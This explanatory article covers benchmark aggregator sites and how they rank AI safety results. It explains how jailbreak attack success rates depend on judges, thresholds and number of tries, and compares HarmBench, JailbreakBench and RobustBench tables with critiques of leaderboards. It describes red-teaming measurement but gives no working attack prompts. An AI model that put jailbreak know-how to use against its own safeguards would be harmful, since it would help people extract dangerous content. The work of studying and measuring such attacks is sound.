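# How benchmark aggregator sites affect which AI safety research gets done and cited

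## What aggregator sites are and how a safety score reaches one

A benchmark aggregator site collects test results for artificial intelligence models from many sources and arranges them in common tables. Researchers use these sites to find the best method for a task, choose earlier work to compare with their own, and see where a field is heading. The early tables mostly covered tasks such as recognising objects in photographs. Today they also cover AI safety research, including tests of whether a model will help with a dangerous request and whether someone can trick it into doing so. Safety results fit into a table less easily than accuracy figures because they depend on several choices by the testers that the score alone does not show. People therefore disagree about whether these sites help safety research by making its results easy to find and compare, or steer it toward whatever scores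 well in a table.

### From a hundred requests to one number

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. A leaderboard is a table that ranks models or methods by their score on a benchmark. Researchers call the best score reported so far the state of the art (SOTA).

Many safety benchmarks consist of harmful requests. Suppose a team writes 100 of them to test a jailbreak, which is any technique for getting a model to answer what it would normally refuse. The team first picks a target model, specifying its version, system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives the model) and sampling settings (which control how random the replies are). The team sends each request once, and a judge decides which of the 100 replies are harmful. The judge may be a person, a classifier trained for the job, or another language model.

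Say the judge is a language model that grades each reply from 0, a flat refusal, to 1, a complete and usable answer. Sixty replies score below 0.3, fifteen land between 0.3 and 0.5, and twenty-five score 0.5 or more. The team still needs a threshold, the cut-off above which a reply counts as a success. It can then work out the attack success rate:

attack success rate = requests whose reply reaches the threshold ÷ all requests

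Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the rate from 25% to 40%, even though the model and the attack are the same.

The success rate also depends on the number of tries, and the 25% is for one try per request. If the team sends each request ten times and counts a success when any of the ten replies is judged harmful, it reports a best-of-K rate, with K equal to 10. If each try had an independent 25% chance of success, that rate would be 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. The rise is usually smaller because real requests differ in difficulty. The judge can also be wrong. If people reread all 100 replies and find 30 harmful ones, including 20 of the 25 that the judge labeled harmful, the judge's precision is 20 out of 25, or 80%, and its recall is 20 out of 30, or 67%.

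The test conditions behind a score are the judge, threshold, target model, prompts and number of tries. *JailbreakBench*, a real benchmark of the same size as the invented one, has 100 harmful behaviours and its own leaderboard. It specifies the threat model, system prompts, chat templates and scoring functions, so a reader of the leaderboard can look up most of the conditions behind a score. Once somebody copies the score into a different table, the reader depends on whichever conditions that table has room to list.

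### Four kinds of site

Some sites copy their numbers out of papers. Wizwand, a start-up's site, does this across machine learning. It has at least 25 tables for HarmBench alone, a widely used collection of harmful requests. The largest holds 487 results and lists the best attack success rate as 100. Another, under the heading "Safety Alignment", lists it as 0. Both count as best because people who build attacks want a high rate, while people who build defences want a low one.

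Other sites run the tests themselves. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models runs them for its HELM Safety leaderboard, which also includes HarmBench. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, which republishes the individual replies, version 1.17.0 covers 81 models and 400 requests. The Center sends each request unmodified and grades the reply with its own safety classifier. The original HarmBench team applied 16 attack methods to the requests and used a different classifier, built on the model Llama-2-13B. A separate Stanford AIMS Lab page preserves those original results for about 29 target models and 140 requests, with two verdicts on each reply, one from the HarmBench classifier and one from a simple search for stock refusal phrases. A HarmBench score can therefore come from a test with or without attacks. Within the HELM table, every model went through the same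 procedure, which isn't guaranteed in a table assembled from papers.

A dashboard merges several tests into a single index. The LibrAI Leaderboard, for example, uses 57 safety datasets to give each model an overall safety score, which it plots against an overall capability score. Its published chart shows models from 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The index is quick to read, but to find the test conditions, a reader has to trace the average back to the individual datasets and then look up how each one was run.

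Finally, paper indexes list papers by task, metric or popularity, with or without their scores. The best known today is Trending Papers, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. Hugging Face's paper pages include safety work alongside other research. The page for *HarmProfile*, a 2026 benchmark that examines the content of harmful answers from leading models, has a link to the code, a short summary and a machine-generated list of similar papers, several of them also about jailbreaks. A reader may follow that list from one safety paper to another without seeing a ranking.

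### Papers with Code, 2018 to 2025

Papers with Code, the best-known aggregator site, was both a paper index and a set of leaderboards. Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor started it in 2018. In *State of Deep Learning and Major Advances*, Taylor (2018) wrote that deep learning was moving too fast to follow, and that the pair had "hacked together" a site connecting papers to code as a first step toward fixing that.

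The site grew quickly. According to Synced's *AI Study Guide* (2019), in February 2019 it had more than 950 tasks, 500 leaderboards and 8,500 papers with code, with most of the data coming from its own annotators. A year and a half later it had over 120,000 papers, 23,000 papers with code and 2,500 leaderboards, according to *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020), a write-up of a Stanford workshop where Stojnic had spoken. By then software gathered the papers and matched them to code, but people still did much of the leaderboard work by hand. Stojnic ended the presentation by asking whether a fully autonomous agent could one day read the papers and track the scores.

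Most of the site's leaderboards were short. *LEGOBENCH* (Singh, Alam and colleagues, 2024) counted 11,470 leaderboards with 70,559 entries in a June 2023 copy of the site's data, or about six entries per leaderboard. The longest, for image classification on ImageNet, had 863. A few very long leaderboards raise the average, so the typical one probably had fewer than six entries, and "state of the art" on it meant the best of a handful of results that someone had entered.

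Facebook, now Meta, acquired the site in December 2019, as Meta AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* (2020) confirms. International Business Times reported that the price was undisclosed but speculated to be around $40 million. Stojnic promised that the site would remain neutral, open and free. The site also gained some official standing when its checklist for releasing code became part of the submission process for the 2020 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in machine learning.

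Papers with Code took a paper's figure as given, but its founders meanwhile had a twin site, sotabench, that produced its own figures. Info-Tech Research Group's *Why Did Facebook Acquire Another AI Startup Atlas ML* describes how sotabench ran the code that researchers submitted and scored it on common benchmarks.

Meta shut down Papers with Code on 24 or 25 July 2025. One of the more detailed accounts is *Papers with Code, retired* (2026) by CodeSOTA, a rival site that advertises itself as the "calmer, stricter successor" and so has reason to make the loss look large. It describes a closure without notice, with error pages first and a redirect within days, and lists what went offline as 9,327 benchmark leaderboards, 79,817 links from papers to code and 5,628 datasets. The leaderboard count is lower than the 2023 figure, perhaps because Singh and colleagues counted each metric on a dataset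 as a separate leaderboard. Coursera, an online education company with less at stake, also dates the closure to 24 July and adds that Julien Chaumond, Hugging Face's chief technology officer, announced a partnership with Meta the next day.

The old address, paperswithcode.com, now leads to Hugging Face's Trending Papers, which still lists papers with code but lacks the tables and has nothing like the old hierarchy of tasks and datasets. The data survives in two archives, one on GitHub and one on Hugging Face, but neither takes in new results. Because the live tables vanished for everyone at once, the closure offers a way to study how listing affects citations.

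### The successors

Several sites have stepped in to replace Papers with Code. Wizwand built its first version on the archived Papers with Code data. According to its change log (Wizwand, 2026), it added "PapersWithCode style" benchmarks in December 2025 and had reprocessed more than 20,000 papers by early January. According to Coursera, Wizwand rebuilt the site again in February 2026 and has since used a language model to decide whether two results are similar enough to share a table. This partly explains why HarmBench results are spread across so many tables.

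CodeSOTA promises to do more than copy results. Its 2026 account says that it will not list a submission whose code does not run, though it accepts a dated source for closed commercial models. But its *How it works* page describes 1,519 results indexed from the Papers with Code archive and lists automated verification as a planned feature. Its April 2026 guide to where readers should look has rows for speech, document reading, vision, code and agents, but none for safety.

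In May 2026 Niels Rogge, of Hugging Face's open-source team, launched paperswithcode.co. Its address is one letter shorter than the old one, which leads to a different site. Rogge uses AI agents to read papers and build the leaderboards, and at launch was checking the results personally. *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels Rogge, 2026) reports that the site had about 3,000 evaluation results after a week. Anyone can submit a paper, including a blog post or a code repository, and an AI system then fills in the task, method, links and scores. A benchmark can now have several metrics, and a button copies a leaderboard as an image for posting on social media.

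This is close to what Stojnic had asked for at the Stanford workshop. Singh and colleagues tested whether language models could build leaderboards and found that they were far from able to do it. Two years later, agents do the first pass and people only check their work.

### What a record holds

Whether a person or a program extracts the score, it has to go into a record with a fixed format. Papers with Code organised its leaderboards by task, dataset and metric, such as jailbreak attack, HarmBench and attack success rate. Its public data files used a format called sota-extractor, according to the site's download notes. *sota extractor* lists seven fields for each row: the model's name, the paper's title, web address and date, links to code, links to trained models, and the metric values. The site's programming interface also allowed some other details. Papers with Code's *Evaluation Table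 Models* lists a text field called "methodology", a yes-or-no flag for the use of additional data, the evaluation date and a link to an outside source.

The record holds nearly enough information for image classification, because the dataset supplies both the pictures and the right answers, the model in the row is the one the paper proposes, and accuracy can be calculated without a judge. A jailbreak result involves an attack, a target model, a judge and often a defence, but the record has only one field for a name.

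| Test condition | Field of its own in the old record? | Where the detail can still go |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Yes: dataset, with subsets | – |
| Target model | Only if the row has no attack or defence to name | Model name, dataset name |
| Version, system prompt, sampling settings | No | Model name, table description |
| Judge | No | Metric name or description |
| Threshold | No | Metric name or description |
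| Number of tries | No | Metric name, such as "ASR@10" |

The interface also had a flag for each metric that could mark it as a "loss", meaning that lower is better. For attack success rate, the flag should be on when the table ranks defences and off when it ranks attacks, so neither setting is right for a table that contains both.

Contributors could still type the missing details into a name or a description. Pages on Wizwand, which has its own format, show that this sometimes works well. On *Black-box LLM Jailbreaking on AdvBench Llama 3.2-11B target (test)*, the title identifies the target model and every row is labeled "50-trial", so a reader at least knows that a score of 95.51 did not come from a single attempt. On the *Safety Evaluation* page, the metric's name includes the judge, a safety classifier called Llama-Guard-3-8B. But one HarmBench table has the metric "ASR (GPT-4o)", and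 a reader cannot tell from that label alone whether GPT-4o was the model under attack or the judge.

Wizwand's table *Jailbreak Attack on JailbreakBench PAIR* compares defences against one named attack, ranking results for three target models in a single list. With no defence, the attack success rate is 82 on Vicuna, 30 on GPT-4o and 4 on Llama-2. These gaps between targets are larger than most of the gaps between defences on the same target. The target's name appears beneath the method, labelled "Model=" in some rows and "Target Model=" in others. The list runs from the highest attack success rate to the lowest, so the first entry is "None", meaning no defence was used.

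The dataset field is also free text, so results for one benchmark can be split across several tables. Wizwand's *SOTA Jailbreak Attack benchmarks and papers with code* has four tables for JailbreakBench under three spellings, with leading scores of 0, 0, 96.33 and 100. It also lists a leading score of 8,712 for AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, on a metric called "AASR". If that is an average attack success rate in percent, as the name suggests, a decimal point was probably lost between the paper and the table.

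## The case for collecting scores in one place

### Too many papers to read

Researchers put up with errors like these because the alternative is to find and read the papers themselves. In *AxCell*, Kardas, Czapla and colleagues (2020), a group that included both founders of Papers with Code, wrote that an "explosion in the number of papers" had made progress in machine learning much harder to track. They built software that extracts scores from the tables in papers, so that people who maintain leaderboards have less to do by hand.

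Stojnic had made a similar case at the Stanford workshop. Mishra and colleagues report that the purpose of Papers with Code, as stated there, was to help people follow the best results on particular datasets and tasks. Singh and colleagues add that citations favour older papers, so authors who use them to choose comparisons may overlook new methods. A table sorted by score lists unknown papers alongside famous ones. Finding new methods matters in safety research because a defence tested only against old attacks can look stronger than it is.

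Niels Rogge gives much the same reason for the 2026 revival, saying that people had loved being able to follow the state of the art across many areas from one site. Rogge added a banner above each abstract that links to the paper's predecessor or follow-up, if it has one, so a reader who finds an old method learns that a newer one exists. Rogge also added support for several metrics, which could make safety tables more informative. A model that refuses every request would get a perfect score on attack success rate alone, so a table could also show the share of harmless requests that each model refuses.

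This argument doesn't require the scores to be very accurate. If the table leads a reader to the right paper, the reader can find the judge and the threshold there, and a misplaced decimal point in the table does little harm. But the table has to be reasonably complete, and results for one benchmark have to be in one place, which they aren't when JailbreakBench appears under three spellings. The reader also has to open the paper. Copying a number straight from the table means using it as a measurement, and that use needs a stronger defence.

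### Public scores as a cause of progress

Donoho (2023), a statistician at Stanford, argues in *Data Science at the Singularity* that public scores help cause progress as well as record it. The argument rests on what Donoho calls frictionless reproducibility, in which researchers share their data, share code that others can rerun exactly, and compete on a challenge. A challenge consists of a public dataset, a fixed metric, a group of competitors and a public leaderboard.

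With shared data, shared code and a challenge scored by a single number, a researcher who hears of a new result can rerun it within minutes, change something and see whether the score goes up. Other researchers see the new score and do the same. The shared score gives researchers a reason to rerun one another's work, and Donoho credits this loop, more than any particular invention, for the speed of recent AI research. He first thought that shared data and code might be enough, but came to accept the need for challenges "against my inclinations".

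Donoho also describes what happens when one part is missing. The last column of the table below gives the nearest equivalent in safety testing and is not from Donoho.

| Missing part | What goes wrong | Donoho's example | Equivalent in safety testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge | No defined task | Exploratory data analysis | A description of one model's failures, with no score |
| Shared code | Nobody can build on the winner's method | The Netflix Prize | A score for an attack or defence whose code is secret |
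| Shared data | No common dataset | Clinical research on private patient records | A company's private set of harmful requests |

Donoho's evidence comes from decades of contests in speech and face recognition, many of them funded by the Pentagon, and from CASP, a contest in predicting protein structures that has run since 1994. Results improved in all of them, but computing power and money grew over the same period. Donoho estimates that the world has perhaps 10,000 times more computing capacity than when the smartphone era began, and the article does not separate the effects of this growth from those of leaderboards. Other researchers had reservations. A journal published the article with 16 discussions, which *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024) lists. Lorena Barba titled hers "The Path to Frictionless Reproducibility Is Still Under Construction", and Juliana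 Freire asked in her title whether the approach can scale beyond machine learning.

Safety tests only partly meet Donoho's conditions. The data is often public, as with HarmBench and AdvBench. The code condition is harder to meet, because even when a team releases working code, the target may be a closed model. If the developer changes or withdraws that model, nobody can repeat the test exactly. Safety tests fall furthest short on the shared metric. Stanford and the original HarmBench team use the same set of requests but score the results with different classifiers, so their scores aren't based on the same metric.

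Donoho warns against relying on the contest alone. When entries are close, random tweaks can win by luck, and other researchers will only notice if they can inspect the method. A site that copies scores from papers supplies the leaderboard and perhaps a link to the code. The rest of what Donoho describes has to come from the papers and from people willing to rerun the experiments.

### Rankings and scores

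Moritz Hardt, of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, defends benchmarks on narrower grounds. In the essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt agrees with the usual complaints, including that benchmarks narrow research, invite gaming and give a skewed picture of what models can do. Hardt suggests that benchmarks worked anyway because model rankings carry over from one test to another, even though scores don't.

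The evidence comes from image classification, where popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, as on ImageNet. The ImageNet order also carries over to many other datasets. Researchers then built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web data similar in size to ImageNet but otherwise as different as possible. They trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch and got the same ranking. The accuracy figures, however, changed even between similar datasets.

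If safety scores ranked models in the right order, an aggregator table could be useful even if the numbers themselves were unreliable. But a company deciding whether to release a model also needs to know whether attacks succeed 2% or 30% of the time, because the top model in a table may only be the best of a bad group.

There is also good reason to doubt that the rankings would be correct. *Position* (2025), a paper that opposes giving AI systems tests designed for people, accepts Hardt's findings but notes that rankings are stable only when all the models learned from the same data. Hardt agrees that language models don't meet this condition. Developers train them on huge and largely unknown collections of text, so one model may have had more practice for the test than another. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) shows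 that such practice distorts comparisons even when nobody has trained a model on the test questions themselves. Safety benchmarks have the same weakness. If one developer teaches its model to refuse requests that resemble HarmBench's and another uses different examples, the first model may rank higher on HarmBench without being safer elsewhere.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, propose giving every model the same training for the task before testing it. That makes sense for someone choosing a model to adapt. But most safety questions are about how the released model behaves, such as how readily it refuses, and extra training would change that. In the 2026 conference version, Zhang and colleagues say that testing models directly is still useful for judging how ready they are to deploy.

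Hardt names two further problems with evaluating language models, and both affect safety tables. First, many benchmarks now average over a range of tasks, and adding a weak model to such a benchmark can change the order of the strongest ones. The safety dashboards described earlier also average, over dozens of datasets. Second, language models are increasingly used to judge answers, and they favour their own. Statistical corrections exist, but when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

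The scoring rule can also change a ranking. The invented target model from the first section has 25 replies out of 100 graded 0.5 or higher and another 15 between 0.3 and 0.5. Suppose a second model has 30 replies in the higher range and 5 in the lower one. The first model looks safer with a threshold of 0.5 (25% against 30%), but the second looks safer with a threshold of 0.3 (35% against 40%).

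*Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compares two benchmarks that test whether AI agents can make software run faster. Eight submissions appear on both, and the two leaderboards order 9 of the 28 possible pairs differently. Rescoring one benchmark's outputs with a rule like the other's reduced that number to 6 and raised the rank correlation from 0.452 to 0.762, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones. Part of the disagreement therefore came from the scoring rule alone, although rescoring the second benchmark's outputs with a rule like the first's reduced agreement.

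The way testers present the questions matters too. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) checked its rankings against those from Stanford's HELM, which shows models some worked examples before each question. On ten benchmarks the average rank correlation was 0.74. On four where a free-form answer had to match a label exactly, it was only 0.25, probably because models that had seen no examples formatted their answers differently. These averages are rough because the check covered three models, and swapping two adjacent models in one benchmark's ranking cuts that benchmark's correlation from 1 to 0.5.

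Hardt's argument therefore gives some support to a table like HELM Safety, where one team runs the same test on every model, although the models' training still differs. It gives much less support to a table compiled from papers that used different judges and thresholds.

### What RobustBench achieved

Research on adversarial examples, an older branch of safety research, shows how a leaderboard can protect its test conditions. An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, that has been changed too slightly to alter its true label but that a classifier gets wrong. When *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a leaderboard for defences against these inputs, the topic had more than 3,000 papers, and it was often unclear which defences worked.

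The usual measure is robust accuracy:

robust accuracy = images classified correctly under every permitted change ÷ all images

Nobody can try every permitted change to an image on a large model, so testers run attacks and count the images the model still classifies correctly. A better attack can only lower that count, so a weak one makes the model look more robust than it is. Researchers who propose a defence usually choose which attacks to run against it.

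An earlier site, RobustML, collected authors' claims and outsiders' attempts to disprove them. It ran no standard test of its own, and outsiders contributed too seldom for the site to keep up with the field. Croce and colleagues instead fixed the test conditions in advance. For the main CIFAR-10 table, an attacker knows everything about the model and may change each colour value in a picture by at most 8 steps out of 255. The team then ran AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with no settings to tune, on the models without involving their authors. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

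The team also excluded three kinds of model, including those with random elements, because all three kinds tend to make standard attacks fail without being much harder to fool. Each entry needed a public paper and a copy of the trained model. If a model's developers had run AutoAttack themselves but not yet sent the model, the team marked the result as unverified in the table.

Each row of the table shows accuracy on unaltered images, accuracy under AutoAttack, the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has produced, and whether the model used extra training data. A flag marks results that may be too high. In a 2021 version, the leading model had 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% under the best attack known, so the standard test was nearly as good as anything else available. The paper for the one flagged model gave a robust accuracy of 52.4%, which a site that copied scores from papers would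 have listed. AutoAttack brought that down to 18.5%, and a further attack by Croce and colleagues brought it down to 7.4%.

Collecting more than 120 evaluations in one place also showed the team patterns that were hard to see in single papers. Several published defences were much less robust than reported, and the best entries were still variants of one established training method. The team released more than 80 of the models, and other researchers soon used them to test new attacks. Six years later, *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark of its kind.

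RobustBench had limits, several of which Croce and colleagues acknowledged. The entry rules could bias the table against unusual defences. Developers could tune a defence specifically to withstand AutoAttack, so the team invited outsiders to try other attacks. Small changes to pixels are only one way to fool a classifier, so a high rank did not guarantee safety in real use. *VanillaBench* adds that the table has no ordinary models for comparison. A reader can see that the leading entry classified 92.23% of unaltered images correctly, but not how much accuracy it lost in becoming robust.

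Jailbreak tests are harder to standardise than robustness tests for image classifiers. An image test can limit the change to each pixel to exactly 8 steps out of 255, but there is no equally natural limit on how someone may phrase a request. Testers can check a classifier's answer against the correct label, whereas deciding whether a language model's answer is harmful requires a judge. The companies behind closed models also don't provide copies for testing. JailbreakBench fixes many of its test conditions, but they are conventions that another team can reasonably reject.

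### Where the fault begins

Croce and colleagues could correct the figure of 52.4% because they had the model. A site that works only from papers can't check scores this way, and it can't record a judge or threshold that a paper omits. Its defenders can fairly say that these problems start in the papers, before the site lists any scores.

*Running Fast Standing Still*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects reviews of several fields in which apparent progress had come from poor comparisons. One review found that methods for pruning neural networks (removing parts of them to save computation) had not improved in a decade, and that researchers had used inconsistent metrics. Another found that recent document search systems had been compared with weak ones and did no better on one standard test than a model from 2009. At the Stanford workshop, Stojnic and two other speakers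 said that differences in data, training and processing made published models hard to compare even on the same benchmark. Safety papers are also hard to compare when they don't make clear what counts as a successful attack.

Aggregator sites can push authors to report more. Papers with Code's checklist for releasing code, which NeurIPS adopted in 2020, is the best example, though its effect is hard to judge. According to Meta AI, the share of accepted NeurIPS papers with code had already risen from 50% to about 75% in 2019, when the conference first required a different checklist, written by Joelle Pineau of Facebook AI Research. That timing suggests that authors respond more to a conference's requests than to an aggregator site's.

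A site can also check claimed scores itself, as sotabench did. According to Dynamically Typed's *Papers with Code sotabench*, sotabench reran the test whenever a model's authors updated the main version of their code, and compared the result with the score they had claimed, allowing a margin of error. This only worked for open models whose authors submitted them.

Critics of aggregator sites can accept all of this and still object to the ranking. A paper normally compares a new method with a few others tested under the same authors' conditions. A table built from 20 papers puts the results of 20 such tests in a single order that none of the papers claimed. *Position* (2026), a paper on what a state-of-the-art claim should require, shows that a ranking can be unreliable even when the scores are sound. For up to 20 leading models on each of ten benchmarks, it measures one model's lead over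 another in three ways: the size of the lead relative to the variation between datasets, the share of datasets on which the leader wins, and the number of datasets one would have to remove to reverse the order. A lead counts as fragile if removing fewer than a fifth of the datasets reverses it. For an index built on 57 datasets, like the LibrAI Leaderboard, that would mean 11 or fewer. Some of the ten benchmarks did worst on the second measure and others on the third. The paper recommends reporting results more cautiously, since making benchmarks larger would not fix the problem.

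The sites are clearly partly to blame. Wizwand's table of defences against a single attack listed the three target models by name, so the site could have made a separate table for each model. When a paper doesn't name its judge, a site could list the result without ranking it.

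## The case against, from earlier leaderboards to safety scores

Researchers were criticising leaderboards well before anyone ranked jailbreaks. The best-known critiques come from natural language processing, computer vision and sociology, and most concern single leaderboards or benchmarking in general. Two used records from Papers with Code, so they also provide evidence about aggregator sites.

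### What one score leaves out

A leaderboard rewards a model only for its rank. People who use the model also care about its cost, its speed and how well it copes with unusual input. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, analysed this mismatch in language processing with the economic idea of utility, the benefit someone gets from a product. Their argument amounts to comparing two functions:

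leaderboard's utility = f(rank)

user's utility = g(accuracy, cost, speed, robustness, fairness, …)

Each user has a different g, but making a model cheaper or fairer never lowers it if everything else stays the same. Such a change has no effect on f.

Suppose two simple models score 78% and 81% on a task, and a very large network leads with 92%. A small model that scores 85% might suit many users, but it would not top the leaderboard, so developers have less reason to build it. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky found that large models scoring above 85% made up most of the leaderboard for SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

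The critics concede that leaderboards had made models more accurate, and that developers still built models that were cheaper to run because users wanted them. DistilBERT, for example, is 40% smaller and 60% faster than BERT and keeps 97% of BERT's language ability. Some leaderboards also rank models on neglected qualities. StereoSet ranks them by how little bias they show. The critique therefore applies more to leaderboards with a single score than to leaderboards in general.

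Such tables were common on Papers with Code. *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues, 2020) examined 32,209 results on 2,298 benchmark datasets from the site. The site listed only one type of metric for 77.2% of the datasets. Accuracy was the most common metric, appearing for 38% of the datasets, usually alone. Accuracy misleads when one answer is much more common than the other. If 95 of 100 replies are harmless, a classifier that labels every reply harmless is 95% accurate but misses all five harmful replies.

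The labels were also inconsistent. Annotators had entered 812 different metric names, including 63 for the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Blagec and colleagues merged synonyms and variants by hand into 187 metrics but could not match 271 names to any metric.

They caution that annotators chose which results to enter, so a paper may have reported metrics that never reached the site. Research may therefore have been less narrow than the 77.2% suggests. If so, the site made it look narrower than it was, which is a more direct criticism of aggregator sites than the original finding.

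### Choosing the tasks

Adding more tasks to a benchmark creates another problem, because somebody has to decide which ones to include. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) tested how much that decision matters, using the scores of more than 55 models on SuperGLUE, which averages eight language tasks. It recalculated the ranking for each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks. These rankings produced six different winners, and almost 60 of the 70 disagreed on the top three models.

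The team found a similar result in computer vision. It ranked 32 models on a benchmark of 19 tasks and compared the ranking for each task with the overall ranking. The rank correlation averaged about 0.60 and was negative for some tasks.

These results seem to conflict with Hardt's evidence that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another, but Hardt's examples all test one skill, image classification, while SuperGLUE and the vision benchmark mix different skills. Six is also a small share of more than 55 models, so SuperGLUE narrowed the choice even if it could not settle it.

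Dehghani and colleagues argue that the research community makes the problem worse. Reviewers ask why a method was not tested on a well-known benchmark, so authors learn to include it. All the papers they checked on improving pretrained language models that had more than 500 citations used GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE. Seven of GLUE's eight tasks involve comparing pieces of text, which favours models with a particular design, even if other designs have merits of their own.

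Dehghani and colleagues cite studies that ease another common worry, that researchers who reuse the same test items for years will fit their methods to those items. The studies built new test sets or examined public competitions, and found less of this than theory had suggested.

### Names that promise too much

Even a well-chosen set of tasks may not measure what people say it measures. Social scientists call this a problem of construct validity. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) make this criticism of ImageNet and GLUE in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. Their title comes from a children's book in which Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world but has only a few arbitrary rooms.

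ImageNet's co-creator Fei-Fei Li described it as an attempt to map "the entire world of objects", but in the 2011 version, 45% of the images whose origin researchers traced came from the United States and only 1% from China. GLUE stands for "General Language Understanding Evaluation", but its creators collected 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues and chose among them partly by practical criteria such as licensing and file format. The claims then grew in marketing. In January 2021 Microsoft described its model's result on SuperGLUE as "an important milestone toward general AI".

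*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes a similar shift across the sciences, where researchers first used benchmarks to evaluate systems and later used them to support claims the benchmarks were not designed to test.

The main reply is that an overambitious name does not make a test useless. Raji and colleagues accept this, and say that the recent deep learning movement would not have been possible without ImageNet. They want benchmarks to cover specific tasks and be named for those tasks, with other methods, such as audits, used for broader questions. But on an aggregator site, whoever creates the table can choose a new heading, so even a modestly named benchmark may appear under an ambitious heading.

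### Crowding onto a few datasets

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, used Papers with Code data to find out whether researchers were concentrating on fewer datasets. For each task they calculated the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. If xᵢ is the number of times papers use dataset i, n is the number of datasets and x̄ is their average use, then:

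G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| ÷ (2n²x̄)

They multiplied the result by n ÷ (n − 1) to correct for small samples. A coefficient of 0 means papers use every dataset equally often, and 1 means they all use the same one. By 2020 the median for a task was 0.60. For example, a task with five datasets, one used 17 times and the others twice each, would have a corrected coefficient of 0.60.

The coefficient rose by about 0.11 from 2015 to 2020, after adjusting for the size and age of each task, though the trend was weaker in language processing. Many papers borrowed datasets built for other tasks. In image generation, only 7.49% of papers used a dataset created for that task. Across the site, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140 uses in the sample.

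Some crowding is useful, as Koch and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers can't compare methods unless they share a dataset, and it takes time to learn whether a new dataset is good. Large datasets are also expensive to make, which partly explains the role of a few rich institutions. Their study doesn't show that Papers with Code caused the crowding. It used the site's records to measure a trend over a period that began three years before the site existed.

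Pressure to publish is one likely cause. Church and Kordoni (2022), in *Emerging Trends*, say the literature is turning into "a giant leaderboard", in which authors report better numbers and less insight. They argue that this "SOTA-chasing" leaves less room for collaboration between rivals and across disciplines. They also warn that inflated claims could cause another AI winter, a period when funding and interest collapse. That has not happened almost five years later, but their argument about collaboration doesn't depend on this prediction.

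### A narrower field

The most ambitious critique covers the history of the whole field. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, combine interviews and archival research with estimates of how many papers appeared on each type of method from 1993 to 2018. By their account, AI researchers before the late 1980s followed many competing theories and often couldn't agree on what counted as progress. After funding dried up, the US government introduced benchmarks to get measurable results on tasks it cared about. For about 25 years, several types of method, each with different strengths, competed on these benchmarks.

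In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin. Its design was close to one from 1989, but it was much larger and ran on graphics chips. From 2013 the number of papers on neural networks rose sharply, while the number on rival methods stayed roughly flat. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which can give high yields but reduces variety.

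Koch and Peterson partly blame benchmarks for this. If a researcher needs a top score to publish in a prestigious venue, the safest project is a small change to the current leading method. A new kind of method may take years to catch up, and its other advantages, such as being easier to explain, don't raise its score. They say that cheap computing power, large datasets and investment by Google and Facebook also pushed the field in the same direction. Their publication data can't separate these causes.

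They say that AI made its most dramatic progress after, and largely because, it accepted outside goals and narrow tests, and they do not argue that the monoculture was a mistake. They think it is impossible to say whether such a field produces knowledge better or worse than open-ended research does. Yann LeCun, one of the field's leaders, was less neutral in a 2017 dispute about whether deep learning needed more theory. He compared researchers who stick to methods they can analyse mathematically to someone looking for lost keys under a street light because that is where the light is.

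Benchmarks can also help outsiders. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning once carried a stigma, and that it took striking results on a benchmark everyone understood to change people's minds. Wilson thinks the change might have taken many more years without ImageNet and similar benchmarks. On this view, leaderboards first helped deep learning gain acceptance and later helped entrench it.

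The way research was judged before leaderboards had its own biases. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) draws on interviews with people who worked in language processing before benchmarks became common. Senior researchers remembered a small community centred on a few American institutions, where people judged demonstrations by how impressive they looked and "everybody knew each other". Some described benchmarks as a way to keep track of progress once the field had grown too large to work that way.

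### What rankings did to law schools

The best-known account of how people respond to rankings comes from sociology. Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder have studied American law schools since 2003, according to the Obermann Center (2013), a research centre at the University of Iowa. Law schools are a good case because one publication, U.S. News & World Report, dominates law school rankings and ranks every accredited school on one scale.

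Espeland and Sauder use the term "reactivity" for the way people change their behaviour when someone measures it. They identify two mechanisms, the self-fulfilling prophecy and commensuration. If a school drops a few places in a ranking for no good reason, strong applicants may go elsewhere, and the next year's weaker figures then seem to justify the drop. Commensuration means converting different qualities into a common measure. One school may train public defenders for a rural state and another may prepare students for corporate firms, but a single scale shows only which one ranks higher.

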